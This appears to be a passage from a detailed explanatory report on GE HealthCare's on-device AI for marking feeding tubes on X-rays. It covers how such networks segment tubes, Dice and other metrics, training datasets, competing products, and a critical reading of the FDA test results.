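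GE HealthCare doesn't say why the software only marks feeding tubes, but a plausible reason is anatomical. Clinicians can judge the height of a breathing tube largely by the distance from its tip to the carina. No single distance is enough to judge the position of a feeding tube, because the tip can appear to be in the right place even when the tube has taken the wrong path. The right place also depends on whether the clinician wanted the tube to end in the stomach or the jejunum, which the image does not show.

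The differences between the algorithms' outputs could cause mistakes. A patient in intensive care often has both a breathing tube and a feeding tube, so one X-ray could produce a yes or no about a collapsed lung, a distance for the breathing tube, and only coloured lines for the feeding tube. Staff used to the first two may assume that the software would have warned them if the feeding tube were in the wrong place.

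### What running on the machine changes

GE HealthCare put the computing for the first Critical Care Suite in the X-ray machine to reduce cost, installation time and security risks. Most AI products for hospitals at the time ran in the cloud or on a hospital server, according to Intel, the chipmaker that worked with GE HealthCare on the suite.

The overlay's most obvious benefit is that bedside staff still get the markings if the hospital's network fails. But the radiologist gets nothing until the connection returns, so the staff would be reading the overlay without the usual backup.

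The software has a limited privacy benefit. The hospital does not have to send images to an outside company for analysis, and GE HealthCare argued in 2021 that this spares the hospital extra security assessments and IT infrastructure. But the X-ray still goes from the machine to the PACS, now with an annotated copy.

Intel published unusually specific speed figures from GE HealthCare's September 2018 tests of its collapsed-lung software for an older mobile X-ray machine, the Optima XR240amx. The test computer had an ordinary desktop processor (a Core i5-4590S) and 16 GB of memory. GE HealthCare used the processor that already ran the X-ray machine, while some other manufacturers add a special chip for AI.

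At first, the software took 3.092 seconds per image. After the engineers adapted it to the processor with Intel's software tools, it took 0.913 seconds. The collapsed-lung model took 0.829 seconds of that, and checks of the patient's position and the type of image took the rest. Intel published these figures to promote its products, but around a second is believable for a model of this kind.

The enteric tube algorithm may well be slower, since it has to outline several structures and find two points on the tube, but it may also run on a better processor. In its summary for the FDA, GE HealthCare gives no processing time and says only that the results appear "immediately".

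If the software shows its markings within a second or two, while the machine is still at the bed, staff can see straight away when it has found no tip, perhaps because the X-ray stops too high, and the radiographer can take another. This speed makes less difference to when feeding starts, because the wait for someone to read the X-ray can last hours.

The suite already includes a check that detects when an X-ray cuts off part of the lungs, but an X-ray can include both lungs completely and still miss the end of a feeding tube. The check might also flag a good feeding-tube image, because radiographers who follow the British standard aim the beam lower than usual and may cut off the tops of the lungs.

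### What it costs

Software on the machine shares a processor that the hospital cannot easily replace, and each machine needs its own update. Zenopa says hospitals can install version 3.0 without buying new equipment. That is probably right for recent machines, but Murphy refers to "compatible" systems, and Intel's account of the first version mentions a hardware upgrade path for older ones. Until a hospital has updated every machine, some will show the overlay and others won't, which gives staff another reason not to draw conclusions from a missing overlay.

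Changes to the algorithm may also be slow. The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a company make specified changes to its AI without a new application each time. The entry *K253502 Critical Care Suite with Enteric Tube Positioning AI Algorithm*, in an online database of 510(k) records, shows that GE HealthCare has no such plan for this product. The algorithm doesn't learn from the images it processes in use. If GE HealthCare retrains it in a way that significantly affects its performance, the company will probably need a new clearance before updating the machines.

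An on-device product also covers only one maker's equipment. A hospital that owns mobile machines from both GE HealthCare and a competitor would get the overlay only when the radiographer brought a GE HealthCare machine.

These limits come mainly from how GE HealthCare has chosen to sell the software. The company's FDA summary describes a self-contained module that could also run in the PACS, on a hospital server or in the cloud. A server could have a faster processor, and one update would reach every user. It might also accept images from other makers' machines, since the company's test set included images from at least eight vendors. But the markings would arrive only after the image reached the server, and bedside staff would need another screen to see them.

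### Other makers' software and the claim to be first

Some products do flag misplaced tubes, but the clearest American example, EFAI's ETT-XR, is for breathing tubes. The FDA cleared it on 20 February 2025 as triage and notification software, according to Innolitics. That regulatory category, which differs from the one for GE HealthCare's tube algorithms, covers software that alerts specialists to suspected problems so that they can look at those images sooner.

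Innolitics' *EFAI Chestsuite XR Malpositioned ETT Assessment System (ETT-XR-100)* describes software that flags an adult's X-ray if the tip of the breathing tube is more than 7 cm above the carina, less than 3 cm above it, or below it. The software is not for detecting a breathing tube in the oesophagus, which is far more dangerous than one placed a centimetre too high. Software can therefore check for much less than its users might assume, and an X-ray without a flag doesn't prove that the tube is safe.

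EFAI's software averaged 2.49 minutes per case in its test. That is much slower than the 0.913 seconds in Intel's figures, but the two are hard to compare because EFAI's time may include moving the image between systems. Another breathing-tube product, qXR-BT from India's Qure.ai, reports the tube's position in less than a minute and works with portable and fixed X-ray machines from any maker, according to FDAnews' *Qure.ai’s Breathing Tube Placement Software Gains 510(k) Clearance*.

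Qure.ai's broader product, qXR-Detect, is closer to GE HealthCare's. It highlights findings on chest X-rays in six categories, including "hardware", according to AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software*. That category may include feeding tubes, or only other devices such as pacemakers. Unlike GE HealthCare's algorithm, qXR-Detect has a change control plan.

GE HealthCare's headline, carried by Targeted News Service, calls Critical Care Suite 3.0 the "first on-device AI for feeding tube detection". None of these products disproves that claim, because EFAI's software and qXR-BT are for breathing tubes, and nothing in the descriptions of qXR-Detect suggests it runs on an X-ray machine.

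GE HealthCare is not the only company to run AI on X-ray equipment. In August 2021, the FDA cleared Samsung software that marks possible lung nodules and works as part of the operating software on Samsung's digital X-ray systems, according to Innolitics. The claim to be first therefore depends on combining feeding tube detection with on-device computing.

Even this narrow claim is difficult to confirm from FDA records. The agency files the enteric tube algorithm under product code QIH, for automated radiological image processing software, which also covers GE HealthCare's breathing-tube algorithm and a program that measures the heart on ultrasound. Feeding tubes have no separate code, so anyone checking the claim would have to read the individual summaries, and a competitor's tube feature could be inside a product with a much more general name. The claim is plausible, but the main evidence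 for it is GE HealthCare's headline.

The feeding tube algorithm seems to be the first in GE HealthCare's mobile X-ray suite to help with a clinical question in children. The company's announcement describes it more broadly, as the first time the suite's mobile X-ray software has supported children. But The ICE Community reported that the AMX Navigate already had AI that checked the quality of children's X-rays, including babygrams.

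### The plan with DeepHealth

GE HealthCare intends to put more AI on its X-ray machines. On 1 December 2026, two weeks after the Critical Care Suite announcement, it said it planned to expand its collaboration with DeepHealth, a subsidiary of the American radiology company RadNet. The two companies have worked together since 2024, at first mainly on breast cancer.

The X-ray part of the plan is still vague. Imaging Technology News' *GE HealthCare, DeepHealth Expand Relationship in X-ray Imaging* (2026) reports that the companies are "exploring" possibilities for on-device X-ray AI, but gives no product or date. It lists DeepHealth's thyroid software and remote scanning as already available for GE HealthCare's ultrasound machines.

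DeepHealth has a possible candidate, software that detects and locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The company announced the software's FDA clearance in September 2026 (*FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). DeepHealth built it on a foundation model, a general model that developers train on very broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Such models are usually large, so running one within seconds on a mobile X-ray machine's own processor could be much harder than running the collapsed-lung algorithm there.

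## How a neural network finds a tube in an X-ray

GE HealthCare has disclosed little about how its enteric tube algorithm works. Its summary for the FDA describes a deep learning algorithm (a neural network with many layers) developed with more than 12,000 images from 15 sources in the United States, Canada, the European Union and India. The algorithm does not learn after release. The summary omits the network's architecture (how its layers fit together) and the number of development images that showed misplaced tubes. Published research shows how such networks usually work, but GE HealthCare may have built its own differently.

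In its test results, GE HealthCare reports overlap scores for the tube, airways and diaphragm, and errors in millimetres for the tip and side port. Researchers normally use overlap to score areas and distance to score points, so the algorithm probably marks the first three as areas and the last two as points.

### Why tubes are hard to find

A feeding tube takes up very little of an X-ray. A size 8 French tube is about 2.7 mm across and a large X-ray detector is about 43 cm across, so even 40 cm of tube covers only about 0.6% of the image. Many research teams shrink the image to 512 by 512 pixels before the network processes it, which leaves the tube about three pixels wide.

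The tube is also faint. Thin devices are harder to see on bedside X-rays because the patient is lying down, contrast is low and several devices may overlap (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026, *Review of Artificial Intelligence for Automated Assessment of Lines, Drains, and Airways*). The ribs and spine also overlap the tube in the image. The abdomen absorbs more of the beam than the air-filled lungs do, so the tube often fades just before its tip. The problem is worse in heavier patients.

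Some X-rays are too poor for anyone to tell where the nasogastric tube is. *Deep Learning–Based Localization and Detection of Malpositioned Nasogastric Tubes* (Wang, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which this was true of 16.9% of portable chest X-rays.

When a pale line disappears behind the spine and reappears below it, a person assumes it is one tube. A network that labels pixels has no built-in rule that tubes are continuous, so it has to learn this from examples, and it often leaves gaps in the tube it marks.

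### Labels, outlines and points

The simplest task is classification, in which the network gives one answer for the whole image, such as whether it contains a feeding tube. Most published systems use a convolutional network. Its first layer slides small filters across the image, each of which responds to a simple pattern such as a pale edge. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the last layer produces a score between 0 and 1. The developers choose a threshold, and a score above it counts as yes.

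Networks are already very good at detecting whether a tube is present. Wang, He and colleagues report areas under the curve (AUCs) of 0.98 to 0.998 for enteric tubes. The AUC is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen image with a tube a higher score than a randomly chosen image without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GE HealthCare's data tag records a yes or no for whether a tube is present.

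Segmentation labels every pixel as tube or not tube, and as diaphragm or not diaphragm. The most common design for tubes and lines is the U-Net. One half of the network shrinks the image in steps, so each remaining point summarises a wider area and the network can use context, such as the position of the lungs. The other half enlarges the result to full size. Shrinking would normally erase a line three pixels wide, so direct links carry fine detail from each step of the first half to the matching step of the second. Many recent systems use nnU-Net, a version that adjusts its own settings to the data.

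Landmark detection finds single points, such as the tip or side port. Developers can train a network to produce a heat map, an image that is dark except for a soft bright spot centred on the point. On a new X-ray, the software takes the brightest place in the heat map as the point's location. If nothing is bright enough, it can report that it found no point, which is useful because some tubes have no side port.

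The software can also find the tip by segmenting the tube and taking the far end of the marked line. This needs no extra network, but if the line breaks off early, the software will put the tip at the break.

Tips are much harder to find than tubes. The system built by Wang, Hwang and colleagues missed the true tip by an average of 1.64 cm at one Taiwanese hospital and 2.83 cm at another. In the review by Wang, He and colleagues, errors for breathing-tube tips were mostly under 1 cm. GE HealthCare reports an average error of about 1.8 mm for feeding-tube tips, but its own test used different images.

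### The Dice score

The usual measure of a segmentation is the Dice score:

Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

A is the set of pixels that the software marked, B is the set that the experts marked, and |A∩B| is the number of pixels in both. Identical markings score 1, and markings that don't overlap score 0.

A small position error lowers the Dice score more for a thin object than for a wide one. Suppose the software and the experts both mark a straight tube three pixels wide, but the software's line is one pixel too far to the left. Two of the three columns overlap, so the Dice score is (2 × 2) / (3 + 3), or 0.67. The same one-pixel shift in a lung 150 pixels wide gives 0.99. A pixel in these shrunken images is less than 1 mm, so a line that scores 0.67 could still be within 1 mm of the experts' line.

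Dice is also useful during training, which adjusts the network to reduce a penalty called the loss. The loss measures how much the network's output differs from the experts' markings. If it were a count of wrong pixels, a network could mark nothing and still get more than 99% of pixels right, because so few belong to the tube. Its Dice score would be 0, so many developers use 1 minus the Dice score as the loss, which the network can reduce only by finding the tube. They calculate it from the network's probabilities instead of its final yes-or-no labels, so that even a small improvement changes the loss.

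Dice has a weakness, which is that it treats every tube pixel as equally important. If the software misses 2 cm of a 40 cm tube and marks the rest perfectly, the score is still 0.97, even if the missing piece is at the carina, one of the most useful parts of the tube for the reader to see.

Park, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Aware Deep Segmentation of Nasogastric Tubes*, tested losses that also penalise broken lines. The best of these, combined with a method of altering the training images, raised the Dice score by 10.9% in X-rays where chest tubes overlapped the feeding tube. Both changes affect only training, so they don't slow the finished software, which would matter if it ran on an X-ray machine's own processor. Wang, Hwang and colleagues gave extra weight to pixels near the tube's tip.

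### Who marks the training images

A network needs example X-rays on which someone has already marked the tube. The best-known public collection is CLiP, which Tang, Seah and colleagues (2021) describe in *CLiP, catheter and line position dataset*. It contains 30,083 chest X-rays from 3,791 patients. Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, hosts the images and ran a contest to classify the position of the lines and tubes.

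Forty-three radiologists, trainees and hospital doctors labelled the images after a 30-minute training session. They labelled a feeding tube normal if its tip was at least 10 cm past the junction of the oesophagus and stomach, borderline if the tip was less than 10 cm past it, and abnormal if the tube was in the airway, ended in the oesophagus or coiled above the junction. Magnification makes distances on a bedside X-ray unreliable, so the labellers judged distance by the patient's ribs. Four lower ribs and the three gaps between them span roughly 10 cm.

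CLiP has three limitations for anyone developing feeding-tube software:

- Only 267 of its 8,344 labels for feeding tubes are "abnormal". Another 2,748, about a third, are for tubes that the X-ray cut off too early to judge.
- It leaves out abdominal X-rays and children under 10. A company whose product covers both, as GE HealthCare's does, would need other images too.
- Nasogastric and nasojejunal tubes share one label, although their tips belong in different places.

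The labels also contain mistakes. When experienced labellers rechecked 5,100 of the combined labels, they disagreed with about 15%.

On some of the images, the labellers also traced the tubes with a line along the centre. To train on an area, a developer has to thicken that line, and the chosen thickness affects the Dice score. In the earlier example, a one-pixel shift gave a score of 0.67 for a line three pixels wide. When both lines are nine pixels wide, the same shift gives 0.89. Dice scores from different studies are therefore a poor guide to which software traces tubes better.

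Wang, Hwang and colleagues used a more elaborate procedure. Nurse practitioners marked the tube, tip, lungs and diaphragm, and emergency doctors corrected the markings. Two other doctors separately judged the tube's position, and a chest radiologist approved everything. The two doctors still agreed poorly on which training images showed a tube in the bronchi, with a kappa of 0.27 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). There were only 12 such images, so a few disagreements would have had a large effect, but reliable labels matter most for these tubes.

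Developers can avoid some of this work by drawing artificial tubes on real X-rays. Because a program draws each tube, its exact pixels are already known and nobody has to mark them. *Endotracheal Tube Detection and Segmentation in Chest Radiographs using Synthetic Data* (Frid-Adar, Amer and Greenspan, 2019) describes a network trained on artificial breathing tubes and then refined on real images. It detected breathing tubes with an AUC of 0.99 on a set of 477 real X-rays. The refinement matters because a drawn tube may be cleaner and easier to follow than a real one.

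GE HealthCare's summary refers to algorithms trained on "clinical and/or artificial data". That wording could include artificial tubes but doesn't establish that the company used them. Artificial tubes could be particularly useful for children's X-rays, since few are public. A review by Wang, He and colleagues includes a network trained on adult X-rays that could still trace tubes and catheters in newborns.

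### Systems that judge the tube's position

Most published systems for feeding tubes judge whether the tube is in the right place, which GE HealthCare's software does not do. Moon, Moon and colleagues (2026) present the latest of these systems in *Unified model with random penalty entropy loss for robust nasogastric tube placement*. It is a single network that traces the tube and classifies its position at the same time. They built it on nnU-Net with 5,674 X-rays from three South Korean hospitals, and added a training penalty to discourage overconfident answers.

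*Deep learning based dual stage model for accurate nasogastric tube positioning* (Park, Moon and colleagues, 2025) uses two networks in sequence. The first, an nnU-Net initially trained on CLiP, traces the tube. The second receives the original X-ray with the trace laid over it and classifies the tube as "complete" (safe for feeding) or "incomplete". The first network's Dice score was 0.92 for the tube but 0.39 for the tip. The paper's main reported score, 0.65, is the average of the two, although Wang, He and colleagues list it as the score for tracing the tube.

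Wang, Hwang and colleagues' system also uses two networks, but the first one traces the lungs and diaphragm as well as the tube. All three systems did worse on images from elsewhere:

| System | X-rays from the developers' main hospitals | AUC there | AUC on outside images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues (one network) | 5,674 | 0.972 | 0.848 (MIMIC-CXR, a public American collection) |
| Park, Moon and colleagues (two networks) | 2,249 | 0.9996 | 0.923 (another South Korean hospital) |
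| Wang, Hwang and colleagues (two networks) | 7,378 | 0.964 and 0.991 | 0.839 (CLiP) |

The figure of 0.972 for Moon and colleagues' system comes from Wang, He and colleagues' review.

The high scores in the third column are uncertain because one of the two test sets behind the Taiwanese results contained only one misplaced tube and the other contained six. With one misplaced tube, an AUC of 0.964 means only that this tube scored higher than about 96% of the correctly placed ones. In CLiP, which has many more abnormal tubes, the same system found 74% of them. About five in six of its alarms were false, mainly because abnormal tubes make up a small share of the collection.

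Moon and colleagues also measured calibration, or how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy. On the American images, their system's confidence was off by an average of 27 percentage points, the best result of the methods they compared. A hospital that displayed these confidence scores next to X-rays could easily mislead its staff.

Differences in X-ray machines and patients probably explain part of the drop in performance on outside images, but the definition of a correct position also varies. Park, Moon and colleagues required the tip to be at least 3 cm below the diaphragm, while CLiP's labellers required it to be 10 cm beyond the junction. A tube that ends 5 cm into the stomach could be safe under the first rule and borderline under the second. Software that only marks the tube avoids this disagreement because the clinician chooses the standard.

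*Pilot Evaluation of a Deep Learning Model for Nasogastric Tube Verification* (Park, Lee and colleagues, December 2025) reports a further test of the two-network Korean system, on 135 consecutive cases from the hospital that had supplied its outside test images. The system caught six of the seven tubes that were not safe to use and wrongly flagged five of the 128 safe ones. Because there were only seven unsafe tubes, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%.

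The tube the system missed was coiled. The first network had traced it correctly, but the second still classified it as safe, probably because the tip appeared low enough. The researchers warn that feeding through it could have been fatal. They suspect that the training images contained too few coiled tubes.

### Large pretrained models

Another approach starts with a network that has already been trained on a very large number of X-rays. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared two such networks from Microsoft, training both further on up to 3.5 million chest X-rays from the Mayo Clinic.

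One model, RAD-DINO, learns from images alone, partly by working out what belongs in hidden patches of an X-ray. The other, MedImageInsight, learns by matching X-rays to radiologists' reports. The researchers added a small segmentation layer to each and tested them on CLiP. They scored the results by Hausdorff distance, which is roughly the largest gap between the software's marking and the experts'. It penalises a stray or missing piece of tube much more than Dice does.

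For nasogastric tubes, the extra training reduced RAD-DINO's distance from 38.9 to 24.8. MedImageInsight's fell from 80.0 to 58.9, and to 49.8 when the researchers also gave it labels for the types of tube in each image. RAD-DINO probably did better because a network that has learned that tubes continue can more easily fill in a hidden patch in the middle of one. Reports are less helpful because radiologists often mention a tube without describing its path.

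Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, can write the report itself. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds et al., 2025) presents one called MAIRA-X, trained on 2.4 million Mayo Clinic studies. The model describes nine types of lines and tubes, including nasogastric tubes. Nine radiologists reviewed its reports and found critical errors in 4.6%, compared with 3.0% of the radiologists' original reports. MAIRA-X was much better than its predecessor at reporting misplaced devices, but it still scored low on this compared with its other tasks.

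A written answer also makes it hard to check whether the model used the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked several models 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They then swapped each X-ray for one for which the correct answer was the opposite. Four of the models did use the image, but about half of their originally correct answers stayed the same after the swap. The questions weren't specifically about tubes, but a fluent sentence about a tube's position could have the same problem. A coloured line is easier to check because the reader can see whether there is a tube beneath it.

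Ranjit, Porya and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-X*, address another weakness of text. It has no threshold that a hospital can raise or lower, so they added a separate part to their vision-language model that gives a numerical score for abnormal tube placement. An intensive care unit could set a low threshold to catch more misplaced tubes and accept more false alarms. The researchers tested the model on 1,047 X-rays from an Indian hospital network. Each of five rare conditions, including misplaced tubes and lines, appeared in 2.6% to 5.2% of the images. They chose the thresholds on the same X-rays, which tends to make results look better than they would be elsewhere, and used cross-validation to estimate the size of this effect.

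### Judging the whole image or working from markings

Early systems for detecting misplaced feeding tubes classified the whole image directly. In *Assessment of Critical Feeding Tube Malpositions on Radiographs Using Deep Learning*, Singh, Danda and colleagues (2019) used 5,475 X-rays, 174 of which showed a tube in the bronchi. On 100 test images, their best network had an AUC of 0.87, a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 76%.

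This approach needs only one label per image, so nobody has to trace tubes by hand. It can also work well for the most dangerous error, a tube in the bronchi. Drozdov, Dixon and colleagues (2023) reported an AUC of 0.98 for this error in *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, but only 0.77 for misplaced tubes in general. A tube running down a bronchus changes a large part of the image, while a tube that stops a few centimetres short looks much like a correct one.

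A whole-image classifier can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Researchers often check for this with a map of the areas that most influenced the answer. When Park, Moon and colleagues made such maps for the second network in their system, some highlighted printed text or the edges of the image instead of the tube. A network that relies on such clues may fail at a hospital that prints its text differently.

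The network may also have learned to ignore which side the tube's tip is on, one of the things British staff have to check. To get more variety from their training images, they flipped half of them left to right, which put the stomach on the wrong side.

The alternative is for the software to mark the tube and nearby anatomy, then work out the answer from the markings. In the purest version of this approach, it would follow rules much like the four questions clinicians use, checking the tube's path, its position at the carina, where it crosses the diaphragm and where its tip lies. Each step is visible, so a clinician who disagrees with the answer can see where it went wrong.

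Ranjit and colleagues provide some evidence for measuring first and judging afterwards. In a separate experiment, they gave an ordinary vision-language model measuring tools for five conditions, such as an enlarged heart. Its average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose by 43.6 percentage points compared with models that took no measurements. But doctors diagnose an enlarged heart mainly from the ratio of two widths, so the gain would probably be smaller for feeding tubes, where checking the position takes more than one measurement.

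Working from markings fails when a marking is wrong. An average tip error of 2.83 cm, as at the second Taiwanese hospital, would be nearly as large as the 3 cm margin in the Korean definition. Wang, Hwang and colleagues' network also had a Dice score of only about 0.43 for the diaphragm, so the measurement would be uncertain at both the tip and the diaphragm. In the Korean pilot, the system failed to trace the whole length of one correctly placed tube and then classified it as unsafe.

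It can also fail when the markings are right but the rule is incomplete. A rule based only on the tip would accept the coiled tube. It would also accept the tube in Schueremans and Hustings' case, which ended just inside the stomach and may have had openings in the oesophagus.

The two-network systems combine both approaches by giving the second network the original image as well as the markings. In Park, Moon and colleagues' tests, adding the traced tube to the image raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 95.1% to 98.8%. Adding the tip marking as well lowered it to 97.3%, probably because that marking was often wrong.

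GE HealthCare's algorithm produces only the markings. If it traced the coiled tube correctly, the clinician would have a good chance of noticing the loop that the Korean system's second network missed. If it left a gap or marked the tip in the wrong place, the clinician would have to catch the mistake by comparing the overlay with the original X-ray.

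## How accurate the software was in the test given to the FDA

The most detailed evidence of how accurate the software's markings are comes from a single standalone test that GE HealthCare describes in its summary for the FDA. The company ran the algorithm on stored X-rays, without clinicians using the software, and compared its markings with those of experts.

### The 954 X-rays

GE HealthCare tested the software on 954 images that it had kept out of development. They came from five sites in North America and the United Kingdom, and from X-ray machines made by at least eight manufacturers. The patients ranged from newborns to people over 65. The images varied in quality and included chest X-rays, abdominal X-rays and babygrams. Some also showed other objects, such as breathing tubes.

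An algorithm that worked only on one maker's images, or only on clean ones, would probably have done badly on this mix. But GE HealthCare put the software on the AMX Navigate first, and the summary doesn't give the number of test images from that machine.

Five expert annotators set the ground truth. They included board-certified general and paediatric radiologists, but it's unclear whether all five were radiologists. Each image was read twice, and an arbitration process settled differences. GE HealthCare doesn't report how often the two reads differed, which would have been useful to know because software can't agree with experts much better than the experts agree with each other.

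As far as the summary shows, the experts used only the X-rays to establish the ground truth. If a tube's tip was too faint for them to see, they presumably recorded no tip. The results for tips therefore cover only those an expert could see, which leaves out some of the hardest cases in practice.

It is also unclear whether all the test images came from different sites than the images used to develop the algorithm. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA gives sampling from "completely different clinical sites" as an example of independent test data. The British test images probably came from new sites, because GE HealthCare doesn't list the United Kingdom among the sources of its development images. The North American test sites, however, could have supplied development images too. Any overlap matters because the Korean and Taiwanese systems did worse on images from outside sites.

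GE HealthCare counts images rather than patients, and the same person could appear several times because patients in intensive care often have an X-ray every day. Wang, Hwang and colleagues avoided this in their training set by using one image per patient. If GE HealthCare did not do the same, its results are somewhat less certain than the intervals show.

### The results as counts

The first three columns below come from GE HealthCare's summary. The last column is an estimate, because the summary doesn't give the number of images used to calculate each percentage.

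| Output and measure | Result | Interval | Estimated count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, sensitivity | 0.992 | 0.982–0.997 | 6 of 710 tubes missed |
| Tube, specificity | 0.975 | 0.947–0.991 | 6 false tubes in 244 images without one |
| Tip, sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.935–0.973 | 21 of 490 tips missed |
| Tip, specificity | 0.941 | 0.901–0.968 | 13 false tips in 220 images without one |
| Side port, sensitivity | 0.931 | 0.904–0.952 | 32 of 470 ports missed |
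| Side port, specificity | 0.859 | 0.801–0.905 | 27 false ports in 190 images without one |
| Tube, mean Dice score | 0.911 | 0.912–0.921 | |
| Airways, mean Dice score | 0.741 | 0.730–0.753 | |
| Diaphragm, mean Dice score | 0.821 | 0.808–0.834 | |
| Tip, mean error | 1.789 mm | 1.222–2.356 mm | |
| Side port, mean error | 2.575 mm | 1.731–3.420 mm | |

The estimates are based on the widths of the confidence intervals, which narrow as the number of images grows. If these are 95% intervals from a standard exact method, six misses among 710 tubes match the reported sensitivity and both limits of its interval. Six false detections among 244 images match the reported specificity and both of its limits, and 710 and 244 add up to 954. Each count could still be off by a few.

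On these estimates, about three-quarters of the test images showed a tube. The share would be much lower in a hospital that ran the software on every bedside chest X-ray. When Wang, Hwang and colleagues sampled such X-rays at random, 9% showed a nasogastric tube at one Taiwanese hospital and 18% at another. If 18% of X-rays showed a tube and the software were as accurate as GE HealthCare reports, then in every 1,000 X-rays it would miss one or two tubes and mark about 20 that aren't there. Roughly one in ten of its overlays would be wrong in this way.

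Most false tubes should do little harm, because a reader who checks the image will find no tube under the software's line. A nurse who has just inserted a tube may be less sceptical because she expects to see one. If the tube has coiled in the patient's throat, above the top of the image, she could mistake a false line along a drain or monitor lead for the feeding tube.

The estimates for the tip add up to 710, which suggests that GE HealthCare scored tips only on images with a tube. If so, the experts saw no tip in about 31% of those images. This is plausible because a similar share of tubes in the CLiP collection are cut off.

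In about 13 of those 220 images, the software marked a tip anyway. These are probably among the more dangerous errors in the test, because the overlay would show the tube ending at a definite point when it actually continued out of sight, perhaps into the duodenum or back up towards the oesophagus.

A missed tip is safer because the reader can see that no tip is marked, but it could lead to an unnecessary second X-ray. In the test, experts could see a tip in about one in 11 of the tube images where the software marked none.

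Detection results were weakest for the side port. The software marked a port in about one in seven images that had none. Missing a port matters more for a tube that ends just inside the stomach, where a port further back may still be in the oesophagus. When the overlay showed no port, the tube had one in about one in six cases, so a missing mark does not rule out a port.

The side-port counts add up to about 660 images, roughly 50 fewer than the tube images. GE HealthCare may have left out images in which the experts couldn't tell whether there was a port, but the summary doesn't explain the gap.

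### What the Dice scores can hide

The tube's Dice score contains an obvious mistake. The printed mean, 0.911, is just below its own interval of 0.912 to 0.921, and any usual method of calculating an interval would put the mean inside it. Murphy gives the company's figure as 91.6%, which is in the middle of the interval, so 0.911 is probably a typing error for 0.916. The error could instead be in the lower limit, since 0.902 would also make the line consistent, but that wouldn't explain the 91.6%. The difference has no clinical importance, but it suggests that nobody checked this line closely before the FDA published it.

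If both limits of the printed interval are right, GE HealthCare probably averaged the Dice scores of only the tubes that the software found. A tube that the software misses completely has a Dice score of 0. Six zeros among 710 scores would make the interval at least 0.012 wide, whatever the other scores were, but the printed interval is 0.009 wide.

A Dice score of 0.916 is very high for such a thin object. Shifting a straight line sideways lowers its score from 1 by the shift divided by the line's width, so a three-pixel line that is one pixel out scores 0.67. A score of 0.916 corresponds to a shift of about 8% of the width, which is less than a quarter of a millimetre for a tube 2.7 mm across.

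Software and experts are unlikely to agree that closely on a faint tube, so the markings GE HealthCare compared were probably wider than the tube. Wang, Hwang and colleagues' system scored only 0.665 and 0.646 for the tube at the two Taiwanese hospitals. GE HealthCare's software may trace tubes better, but a thicker marking could explain much of the difference.

A missing tip lowers the Dice score no more than a gap of the same length higher up the tube. If the software traces a 50 cm tube perfectly but stops 3 cm short of the tip, the score is (2 × 47) / (50 + 47), or 0.97, which is higher than GE HealthCare's average.

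If the software instead traces the whole tube but continues the line 3 cm too far, the score is (2 × 50) / (50 + 53), also 0.97, but this error could be much more dangerous. If the tube ended in the oesophagus, just above the stomach, the extra 3 cm could make it look as if it had reached the stomach.

*Beyond Volume Overlap*, a 2026 paper on tracing the heart's arteries in scans, shows that a good average score can hide missed branches. The artery-tracing software had a mean Dice score of about 0.81 on 200 test cases, but it missed 39.5% of the thinnest branches and 4.5% of the thickest. The thinnest branches made up 1.2% of the total volume, so missing them barely affected the score. The problem should be milder for a feeding tube, which has about the same width throughout. But the tube often fades in the abdomen, so the software's traced line is most likely to break off near the tip, the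 part the reader most needs to see.

*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists small structures, complex shapes and imperfect expert markings among the situations where Dice can mislead. For tubular shapes, *Metrics reloaded* (2022) recommends a version called centreline Dice, which measures how much of each marking's centre line lies inside the other marking.

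Centreline Dice would fix only part of the problem. A line three pixels wide that is one pixel out would score 1 instead of 0.67, which is sensible because such a small shift rarely matters to a clinician. But the tube with the missing 3 cm would still score 0.97, so a test also needs a separate measurement of the tip, which GE HealthCare provided.

### The airways and diaphragm

The airways have the lowest Dice score, 0.741, although the overlay probably helps readers most at the carina. If the software and the experts marked areas of equal size, about a quarter of each marking would lie outside the other.

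How much this matters depends on where the markings differ. A bronchus has no obvious end on an X-ray, so people can reasonably stop marking it at different points. If the experts marked 5 cm of a bronchus and the software marked the first 3 cm, the score would be 0.75, even with the carina in the right place. But a marking with the carina a centimetre too low could score about the same and mislead someone checking whether the tube passes between the bronchi. The summary doesn't give an average error in millimetres for the carina, which would have shown how accurately the software locates it.

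The software scored 0.821 on the diaphragm, nearly twice the roughly 0.43 that Wang, Hwang and colleagues' system achieved. The comparison is weak because the two teams may have marked the diaphragm differently, one as a thin line and the other as a broad band. Clinicians also need the marking to be accurate where the tube crosses the diaphragm, and the average over the whole width could be good even if that part was poor.

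### A small average error with some large ones

The tip's average error of 1.8 mm hardly matters in an adult, whose tube should end about 10 cm into the stomach.

Individual errors seem to have varied widely. If GE HealthCare averaged the errors for about 470 tips, an interval of 1.222 to 2.356 mm implies a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 6 mm. That is more than three times the average error, which can happen only if most errors are very small and a few are large.

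For example, 461 tips with an error of 1 mm and eight with an error of 5 cm would produce almost the same average and spread. The real errors surely took more than two values, and may have included more at 2 or 3 cm and none at 5 cm. But at least one tip error must have been over 2 cm, because smaller errors with that average could not vary so much. By the same reasoning, at least one side-port marking was off by more than 3 cm.

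GE HealthCare doesn't say how close a marking had to be to the tip to count as finding it. The average error seems to include errors of more than 2 cm, so some markings counted as finding the tip were probably well away from it. The share of tips that the software marked in roughly the right place would then be a little below the reported sensitivity of 95.7%.

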